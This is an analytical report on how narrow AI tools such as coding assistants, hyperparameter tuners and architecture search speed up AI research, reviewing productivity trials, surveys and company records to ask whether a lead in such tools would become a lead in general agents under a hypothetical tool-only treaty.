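# Narrow AI tools that speed up AI research, and whether a lead in them becomes a lead in general agents

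## The question and what is needed to answer it

Companies that build AI now use it for a good part of their own research. AI systems write and repair code, choose settings for training runs, test neural network architectures, rewrite the low-level programs that run on chips, and help engineers design the next chips. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call this the automation of AI research and development, and they include any use of AI that speeds up the research. It is an open question whether a country that leads in such systems also leads in building much more general ones. The question would become pressing if governments ever agreed to allow these research tools but forbid the more general systems.

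Suppose states sign a *tool-only agreement*, which lets them build narrow tools but not general agents. A *narrow tool* is an AI system made for one class of task; it works when a person uses it and returns a result for that person to apply. A *general agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, across most kinds of work, with little supervision. No such treaty exists, but *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) propose roughly similar limits.

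After some years, one state, the *leader*, has the best research tools. Another state, the *defector*, has worse tools, decides to break the agreement, and secretly starts a general-agent program. At some point the leader finds out and starts its own program. Which state has a general agent first?

The defector has a head start and the leader has better tools, so a lot depends on how much time better tools save. If the defector needs 24 months and the leader finds out after eight, the leader has 16 months to do the same work, so it must work at least one and a half times as fast as the defector. The defector has tools too, so the leader would gain no ground if both sides' tools tripled their pace.

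A government considering breaking the agreement would first want to know whether a lead in tools becomes a lead in general agents. If good tools turn quickly into a general agent, a head start of some months gives a defector little advantage, because the leader in tools can start late and still win. Defecting is then no longer worthwhile, which makes the agreement more stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same argument about AI agreements in general, that defecting is less worthwhile the harder it is for a defector to build up a large lead.

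If the leader can quickly turn its tools into a general agent, the agreement is safer from a state that is behind, but it could be less safe from the leader. A leader that can build a general agent within a few months can do so unprovoked, and the other parties would have only those few months to notice and respond. If the conversion is slow, the leader is less of a threat, but its tools also give it little protection if another state cheats, so all parties have to rely more on inspections.

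*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI. The central quantity is time, because the pause holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program would need less and less time. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it started on the first day of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in. Given the assumed costs of monitoring, the agreement stops being worth keeping once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9.

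Gan takes the inputs from a scenario, so the estimate of month 18.9 is not reliable enough to plan around. But the mechanism seems to apply to a tool-only agreement too, perhaps more strongly. Under such an agreement, research tools would keep improving along with the chips, and any improvement that speeds up research in general would also shorten the time a state needs to break out.

### How a modern AI model gets built

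Work on a model starts with an idea, such as a change to the network, a different mix of training data, or a new way of scoring the model's answers. Somebody writes the code, then the team trains small models with and without the change and compares them. If the change helps, they try it at a larger scale, since something that works in a small model may do little in a big one. The company goes through many rounds of this before it commits to the large training run for the model it means to release.

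The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the remaining stages. In the large run, known as pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. The run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers fit the base model to its purpose by training it on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. Post-training needs only moderate compute but a great deal of human work. Finally, developers build software around the model, called scaffolding, which lets it make plans, remember details, and use a web browser or a computer. Scaffolding is a large part of the difference between an agent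 and a model that only answers questions.

AI research takes people, compute and data. Toner and colleagues divide the people roughly into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor the experiments, fix bugs and assemble data sets.

Compute also needs dividing into *experiment compute*, the computing power spent on testing research ideas, and *training compute*, the computing power spent on the run that produces the finished model. People who talk about the cost of a model usually mean training compute, which is the smaller expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs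 of models it released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate shares of 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder includes experiments, but also things like generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. The figures also measure dollars rather than calculations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so, a tool that made final runs free would leave more than three quarters of research compute spending in place at all three companies.

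Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab needs experiment compute to find out which of its researchers' ideas are good, and that more chips are no use without ideas to test. This is the main reason doubling programmers' speed does not double a company's progress.

### The tools

Four kinds of tool matter here. Coding assistants write, complete and debug programs for an engineer, who decides what to keep. Search tools for settings and architectures make choices that an engineer would otherwise make by hand before training, such as the size of each correction to the model or the layout of the network. Kernel optimisers rewrite *kernels*, the small, heavily used programs that carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices, so that the same chip does more work per hour. Chip-design tools help engineers arrange and check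 the circuits of future chips.

These tools mostly do engineering. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder, with coding, performance optimisation and chip design on the lowest rung. The higher rungs are, in order, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of a whole research program. Architecture search is slightly above the lowest rung, because choosing a network's layout used to depend on a researcher's ideas, but it searches only among the options people give it.

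The tools also differ in how soon their results can be used. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, separate software advances (better data, algorithms, code and research processes) from hardware advances (more and better chips). A company can use a software advance in its research almost at once, while a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction, which usually take years. In a 16-month race, a chip-design tool therefore helps mainly through the chips it has already helped to produce.

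Today's most useful coding products are not narrow tools in the sense above, which complicates much of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, among AI agents. Both run on general-purpose models. A strict tool-only agreement might forbid them or allow only cut-down versions, so a measured gain from such a system is probably closer to an upper limit on what a narrow tool would give than to a fair estimate of it.

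### Three different speeds

Reports of how much AI speeds up AI research often disagree because they measure different things. Three quantities need keeping apart.

*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do everything, including meetings, reading and thinking, to match what they get done with it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a labour uplift of ten as researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a much stronger condition than having ten times the staff, because people get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results. AI writing 90% of the code does not imply a labour uplift of ten either. Labour uplift also differs from how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI, because people with an AI assistant take on small jobs they would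 otherwise have skipped.

*Software progress* is the gain in what a model can do for a given amount of training compute. An example is a new training method that gets the same results from half the compute. Software progress depends on both labour and experiment compute.

*Overall progress* is the gain in what the best models can do from software progress and growing training compute together. Cotra treats it as the software gains multiplied by the training compute. Their growth rates therefore add, so speeding up one of them speeds up overall progress by a smaller proportion.

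A worked example shows how far apart the three can be. It comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by an AI safety research group about a claim concerning one of Anthropic's models. Suppose the labour uplift is 4. Experiment compute stays where it was, so the staff cannot test four times as many ideas, and software progress speeds up only about 2.15 times. About two thirds of overall progress comes from software, on Redwood Research's guess, and the other third comes from larger training runs, which go on growing at the old rate however fast the staff work. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

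2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

An advance that used to take a year now takes just under seven months. That is much faster, but still more than twice the three months that "four times more productive" might suggest. Redwood Research offers the constants as rough guesses, and the calculation describes only the speed at the start, before good ideas become harder to find.

Even people inside the field can easily fall into this confusion. In a note for the evaluation group METR, Kwa (2026) compares an estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic with the company's own much lower figure for the pace of its progress. Kwa argues that the two probably describe different quantities, since the pace of progress also depends on compute.

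### The steps of the estimate

Predicting who will win the race to build general agents from who has the better coding assistant requires a series of estimates, most of which depend on earlier ones. An error in an early estimate carries through to the final one and may grow.

1. Measure what each kind of tool adds on its own task. The units differ: hours of a programmer's time, trial runs avoided, work done per chip, months of chip design.

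2. Turn those gains into labour uplift or extra compute, then into software progress, then into overall progress. A coding assistant saves labour, while a faster kernel has the same effect as owning more chips. Much here depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. If it is low, a lab with brilliant tools and few chips soon gets stuck.

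3. Compare the result with the measured pace of progress at companies that already use AI heavily. If the estimate implies a speed-up that nobody can find, one of the earlier numbers is too high.

4. Judge whether the gains compound. Better tools help people build better tools, and in principle this could lead to *self-sustaining acceleration*: progress that keeps getting faster although no outside input, such as people or chips, grows. Chan and colleagues name four kinds of friction that work against it. Ideas get harder to find, compute and data run short, some tasks resist automation, and some processes just take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

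5. Work out how much of the advantage carries over to a general agent. Faster kernels will speed up almost any training run, but a general agent also needs abilities that none of the narrow tools has. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe could not agree on a closely related point, whether AI that is very good at AI research would be good at much else without costly extra data and training.

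6. Subtract whatever the defector can copy. It can read published papers, hire people, steal code, or use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An advantage that the defector also has by the time the race starts does nothing for the leader.

7. Put the remaining advantage together with the head start, the compute on each side and the time the leader needs to find out and react, and see who finishes first. The leader's starting point matters here as well as its speed, since a state that has kept to the agreement may have to build its general-agent program from nothing.

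## Measuring what coding assistants add

Researchers have measured coding assistants many times, with very different results. In a careful trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A year later, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures can be right, because the products changed a great deal in between, and the first figure measures hours per task while the second measures lines of code.

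### From completing lines to running tests

Early assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes three features that Google's engineers had in the summer of 2024. One suggested the next line or lines, which the engineer could accept by pressing a key. Another adapted pasted code to the code around it. A third turned a request in plain English into a suggested change at a chosen spot. Chatbots worked similarly, but the engineer copied the code across by hand. With all of these tools, the engineer still ran the program, read the error message and decided what to try next.

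An agent takes over that cycle. The engineer describes a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the model searches the project for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the software around the model sends it the error message and the model edits the code again, until the tests pass or the engineer has to step in. The code editor Cursor already had an agent like this in early 2025. Agents have since become much better at working unattended. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own Claude models, agents there now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

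*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of coding assistants using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a project, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%. A tool-only agreement that allowed autocomplete but not agents would rule out most of this gain.

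Agents have also taken over chores around the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of the company's agents by type of research work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them.

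Anthropic describes a typical case. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

### Two randomised trials

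Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with a typical study using about five. Time on a task is one of the simplest, and a randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure an assistant's effect on it, because access to the AI is assigned by chance.

Paradis and colleagues ran such a trial with 96 Google engineers. Half had the three AI features, and all had the same task of changing ten files of unfamiliar code so that an invented product would record its messages. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 without it. After adjusting for factors such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated a time saving of 21%, equivalent to working about 1.27 times as fast. The margin of error is wide, from a 40%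 saving to a 3% loss.

In one earlier trial of GitHub's Copilot, an assistant similar to Google's, freelancers finished a small exercise 56% faster. In another, developers at their ordinary jobs completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before merging). Google's result is close to the second figure, and Paradis and colleagues suspect that the freelancers' mixed experience explains much of the difference.

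A set task may not resemble real work. Google's engineers did not know the code they were changing, and the job had to fit into three hours. They could tell they had finished when all the tests passed, but research code rarely has such a clear end point.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI in a very different setting, with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they used it, they mostly worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, although they had expected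 it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

To find out why, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, ten seconds at a time. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The likely causes include the programmers' expertise, which left the AI little to add, and the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Over-optimism about the AI probably contributed, presumably because people kept using it on jobs where it did not help.

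The slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured applies to earlier tools, and they warned that more reliable AI could speed up the same people on the same projects. The finding that still matters is that the programmers misjudged the tools' effect by about 40 percentage points, even after weeks of using them.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February METR (2026) explained why it no longer trusted the results. In the raw data, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The margin of error for both groups included zero.

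The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. A growing share refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

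Task times were also hard to measure. Some developers in the trial ran several agents at once, and a developer who works on something else while an agent runs cannot easily say how long either job took.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the raw figures, but it cannot say by how much. A blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The missing tasks are probably more like those with larger gains, so the overall figure is likely too low. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or a return to set tasks. Neither would fully solve the problem, because developers lose more by working without AI as the tools get better.

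### Time saved and value added

Even a perfect trial would miss part of a tool's effect, because people with a new tool change what they work on. A May note from METR (2026) uses a small example to show how much this matters. An engineer works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, while a document takes as long as before.

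The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But the engineer uses the spare time to write more pull requests and ends the day with four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI, that would have taken 12 hours, so measured on the new work the gain is 50%. The gain in value lies somewhere between the two. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has grown by a factor of

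√(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) ≈ 1.41,

or 41%. In general, provided people know where AI helps them and divide their time sensibly,

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks.

The differences between these figures grow as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, the same method gives a gain of 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. METR calls low-value jobs "Cadillac tasks" when people take them on only because AI has made them quick.

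In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but it would be a mistake to count them as four years of saved research labour, because presumably nobody would have spent that long on them.

### What people report

Survey respondents tend to report the time saved on their new work, which is the highest of the three figures. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, published in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected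 2.5 times by March 2027.

Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

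In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times. Anthropic restricted the question to projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that people still answer Anthropic's surveys with their present mix of tasks in mind, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than reported.

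METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research would prefer outsiders to run such surveys and to question employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge their teams' output more soberly than the teams do.

Records of people working with agents depend less on memory. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR compared this with the time each person actually spent. Across the seven people, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the actual time. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

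METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. The model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same transcripts, and some of the work was Cadillac work. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without an agent. A researcher who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall.

### From more code to more software

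Company records avoid the problem of self-report, but most of them measure how much code is produced. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. These engineers merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents, according to an estimate based on colleagues who never used them. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months.

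Engineers who adopt a new tool early may differ from others, so some of the 24% could have another cause. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by analyzing the data as if the agents had arrived three months earlier, and found no effect at that date. They also warn that counting pull requests favors people who make many small changes and can miss a drop in quality. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools, and they disclose this.

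More code does not always lead to more finished software. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% rise in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the steps that people still do. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is low, so extra AI output cannot easily make up for a shortage of human work. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not grow.

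*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found something similar in records from about 700 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects they completed did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviewing had become the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and reviewers asked for revisions more often.

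These firms mostly do ordinary software work, and research could differ. Researchers can throw away an experiment's code once they have the result, so it may not need such careful review. But many experiments still have to wait for chips.

### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The estimate is about AI research, so the AI companies' own records should be the most relevant, but many of their figures measure how much staff use AI rather than how much it helps them. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

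OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means agents run for a total of 24.8 hours, often side by side, for each eight-hour day a person works. An agent that runs all night on a bug without fixing it adds to both the spending and the running time.

Success rates are more useful. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for both short and long tasks. However, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who has to keep checking on an agent saves less time than the length of the task suggests. OpenAI left out sessions with unclear outcomes,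 which may also make the agents look better than they are.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments per person, and the number reached a record high in August 2026. The company is cautious about saying what caused the increase, because its computing power also grew a lot over the same period.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, still infers from it that researchers more than doubled their output. Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it has at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, because people can't review code as fast as Claude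 writes it.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a job without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rise is large enough that some of it is surely real, but Claude itself does the judging and could be too generous, and staff may have changed which jobs they give it.

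Choosing what to do next is a harder test because it calls for research judgment. Claude is very good at reaching a goal that someone else has set. For example, it made a small training program about 52 times faster. To test its judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the two choices. It preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

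Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, and a second opinion of this quality could save a researcher some wasted days, but this is not evidence that Claude could run the research.

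In one experiment, Anthropic let agents run a whole research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It scored attempts by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Agents can now do a great deal of research when progress is easy to score, but much of AI research has no easy way to score progress.

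Outsiders can check only part of what the companies report. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Which measure to trust

| Question | Best measure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How much time does an assistant save on a given job? | A randomised trial with the tasks fixed in advance | Goes out of date quickly, and developers avoid working without AI |
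| How much more useful work does each person do? | A survey about value, which includes managers | Answers probably run high |
| How much more finished work does an organisation produce? | Records of completed projects and releases | Mostly covers ordinary software firms |
| How much can an agent do without help? | Success and intervention rates by task length | The company's own AI often does the judging |
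| How widely do researchers use agents? | Spending, running time and share of code | Does not measure the benefit |

The Google trial, in which engineers worked about 1.27 times as fast on a coding task, is still the closest match for a strictly narrow tool. For present-day agents, a reasonable starting estimate is that each person produces 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That range comes from people's own estimates, which were probably too high, but agents have also improved since the spring of 2026.

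Most of these figures compare AI with no AI. The Microsoft study comes closer to comparing a leader's tools with a defector's, because its engineers had already used older assistants for years. The 24% is therefore the gain from newer tools over older ones. In the GitHub data, developers with autonomous agents made twice as many commits as they would have with autocomplete alone. A leader whose coding tools are a generation ahead might therefore produce between a quarter more code and twice as much, with a smaller advantage in finished work.

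## Measuring what automated search for settings and architectures adds

Even with a faster coding assistant, researchers still have to decide what to try next. They have long used search tools to help with two kinds of choice. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that people fix before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples moves the model's internal numbers, or weights. The *architecture* is the layout of the network: how many layers it has, how wide they are and how information passes between them.

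A search tool mostly saves experiment compute, whereas coding assistants save hours of work. The search tool finds good settings or architectures in fewer trials, or uses less compute per trial. The natural measure is how much compute it needs to reach a given result, compared with another method or a person.

### Tuning settings

Grid search is the simplest method. The engineer picks a few values for each setting and trains a model with every combination. Five values for each of six settings means 15,625 training runs.

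Random search draws each setting at random from a range. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that it usually beats a grid of the same size, because only a few settings matter much for any one model. A five-by-five grid tests five learning rates, while 25 random trials test 25. The number of trials needed is also easy to work out. Each trial has a 5% chance of landing among the best 5% of combinations, so the chance that at least one of 60 trials lands there is

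1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

This holds for any number of settings. But the best 5% of a badly chosen range can still perform poorly, and nobody can afford 60 full training runs of a large model.

Bayesian optimisation uses earlier trials to choose the next one. After a few random trials, the program fits a statistical model that predicts the loss (the trained model's error) for any untested combination, and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the combination x with the highest expected improvement,

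EI(x) = E[max(0, L* − L(x))],

where L* is the lowest loss so far and L(x) is the uncertain loss at x. A combination can score well because it looks good or because the program knows little about it. The program trains a model with those settings, updates its predictions and repeats.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) saves compute by stopping weak trials early. For example, 81 trials start with one unit of training each. The best 27 continue to three units, the best nine of those to nine, and so on until one trial reaches 81 units. Each of the five rounds uses at most 81 units, for a total of at most 405, whereas training all 81 trials to the end would take 6,561. Some settings start slowly but end up ahead, so Hyperband runs this procedure several times, sometimes with fewer trials and more training before the first cut.

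Even this is too expensive when a single full run costs millions of dollars. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, therefore tune a small model and transfer its settings to a large one. Normally the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. Their method, muTransfer, rescales each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width, which keeps the best values roughly constant. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters (weights) and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning cost 7% as much as the full training run, and the larger model beat OpenAI's published results for that size.

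All of these methods are public and run on ordinary software, so in a race both the leader and the defector would have them from the first day.

### Searching for architectures

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to design other networks by making a series of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. They trained each network on images, then tested it on images it had not seen. Reinforcement learning used the test score as a reward, making the controller more likely to repeat choices that had scored well. The search tried 12,800 networks and used 800 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for about four weeks. The highest-scoring network roughly matched the best human designs of the time.

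Most of the cost came from training every candidate from scratch. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, instead trained one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. The candidates share its weights, and the whole search took less than a day on one GPU. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, also dropped the controller. Wherever the network could use one of several operations, they used a weighted mixture of all of them:

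mixture(x) = p₁·o₁(x) + p₂·o₂(x) + …

Here the o's are the candidate operations and the p's are weights that add up to one. Training adjusts the p's along with everything else, and at the end the operation with the largest p stays.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a much simpler method that kept the weight sharing but picked architectures at random. It beat Pham and colleagues' method on a standard image task and a standard language task, probably because people had already filled the search space with good designs, so almost any method would find one. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, came from human researchers rather than a search of this kind.

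### Loops run by language models

Classical architecture search chooses among options that people listed in advance. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that it also leaves the loss function and the training schedule unchanged. A language model that edits the training code can change any of these.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-Arch to search automatically for better forms of linear attention, which needs less compute than the standard mechanism transformers use to relate words to each other. One part of the system proposes a design and writes the code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyzes the results to guide the next round. ASI-Arch tried 1,773 designs in tiny models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them outperformed DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. Xu and colleagues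 retested about 150 designs in models of 340 million parameters and scaled the best five up to 1.3 billion. The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours.

At the largest size, 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points over 14 tests. Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. The gain therefore persisted after a 65-fold increase in size, though frontier models are still far larger. Across the five finalists, the gain averaged 0.77 points on tests that had guided the search but 0.29 on new ones.

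Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the idea in March 2026 with a much simpler program called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change only if the model predicts text better. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster. A chart in Garry's List shows another run, in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. Many were adjustments to settings, such as halving the batch size or doubling a learning rate.

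If the agent mostly adjusts settings, a classical tuner might do just as well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each on Karpathy's task. The score is in bits per byte, where lower is better, and every method started from about 0.991. Random search reached 0.987. An agent that edited the code reached 0.981 with Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, reached 0.9768 by tuning 14 settings.

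The gap between Opus 4.6 and TPE is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the two are tied. The comparison favours the agent because it ignores the cost of running the language model. In early 2026, then, a strictly narrow tool could do this job about as well as an agent.

A hybrid in which Opus 4.6 could overrule a classical tuner on 30% of trials scored best, at 0.974. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model instead designs a starting network and a list of options, and a conventional search refines them. Even when a standard network replaced the model's starting design, 160 trials using the model's list beat 500 trials of an older method on two tasks.

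Newer systems take on larger pieces of research. *AutoScientists* (2026) ran three teams of agents in parallel on Karpathy's task, one each for the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) and the schedule. In *Athanor* (2026), agents carried out post-training from start to finish for about $12,000 in GPU time and model use. The clearest limit was that the agents' ideas were too similar, and running the experiments was no longer the main difficulty.

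### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides the best record of how people and AI improve the same training program. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed score on eight GPUs as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR sorted the records by how deep the idea was. Upgrading software or adjusting a setting counted as shallow, and adaptations that took some expertise counted as moderate. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Speed-ups multiply, so deep ideas and breakthroughs account for only the remaining factor of about 1.5. When METR sorted the records by origin, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the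 contest 1.6.

These figures understate the value of inventions. One contributor gained 30% by switching to a newly released attention library, a simple change that relied on someone else's sophisticated work. Inventions also became more common as the easy imports ran out, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always alongside a person, and all four were shallow or moderate. METR doesn't conclude much from this, because four is a small sample and a random handful of recent human records would look similar. One of the agents did find that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

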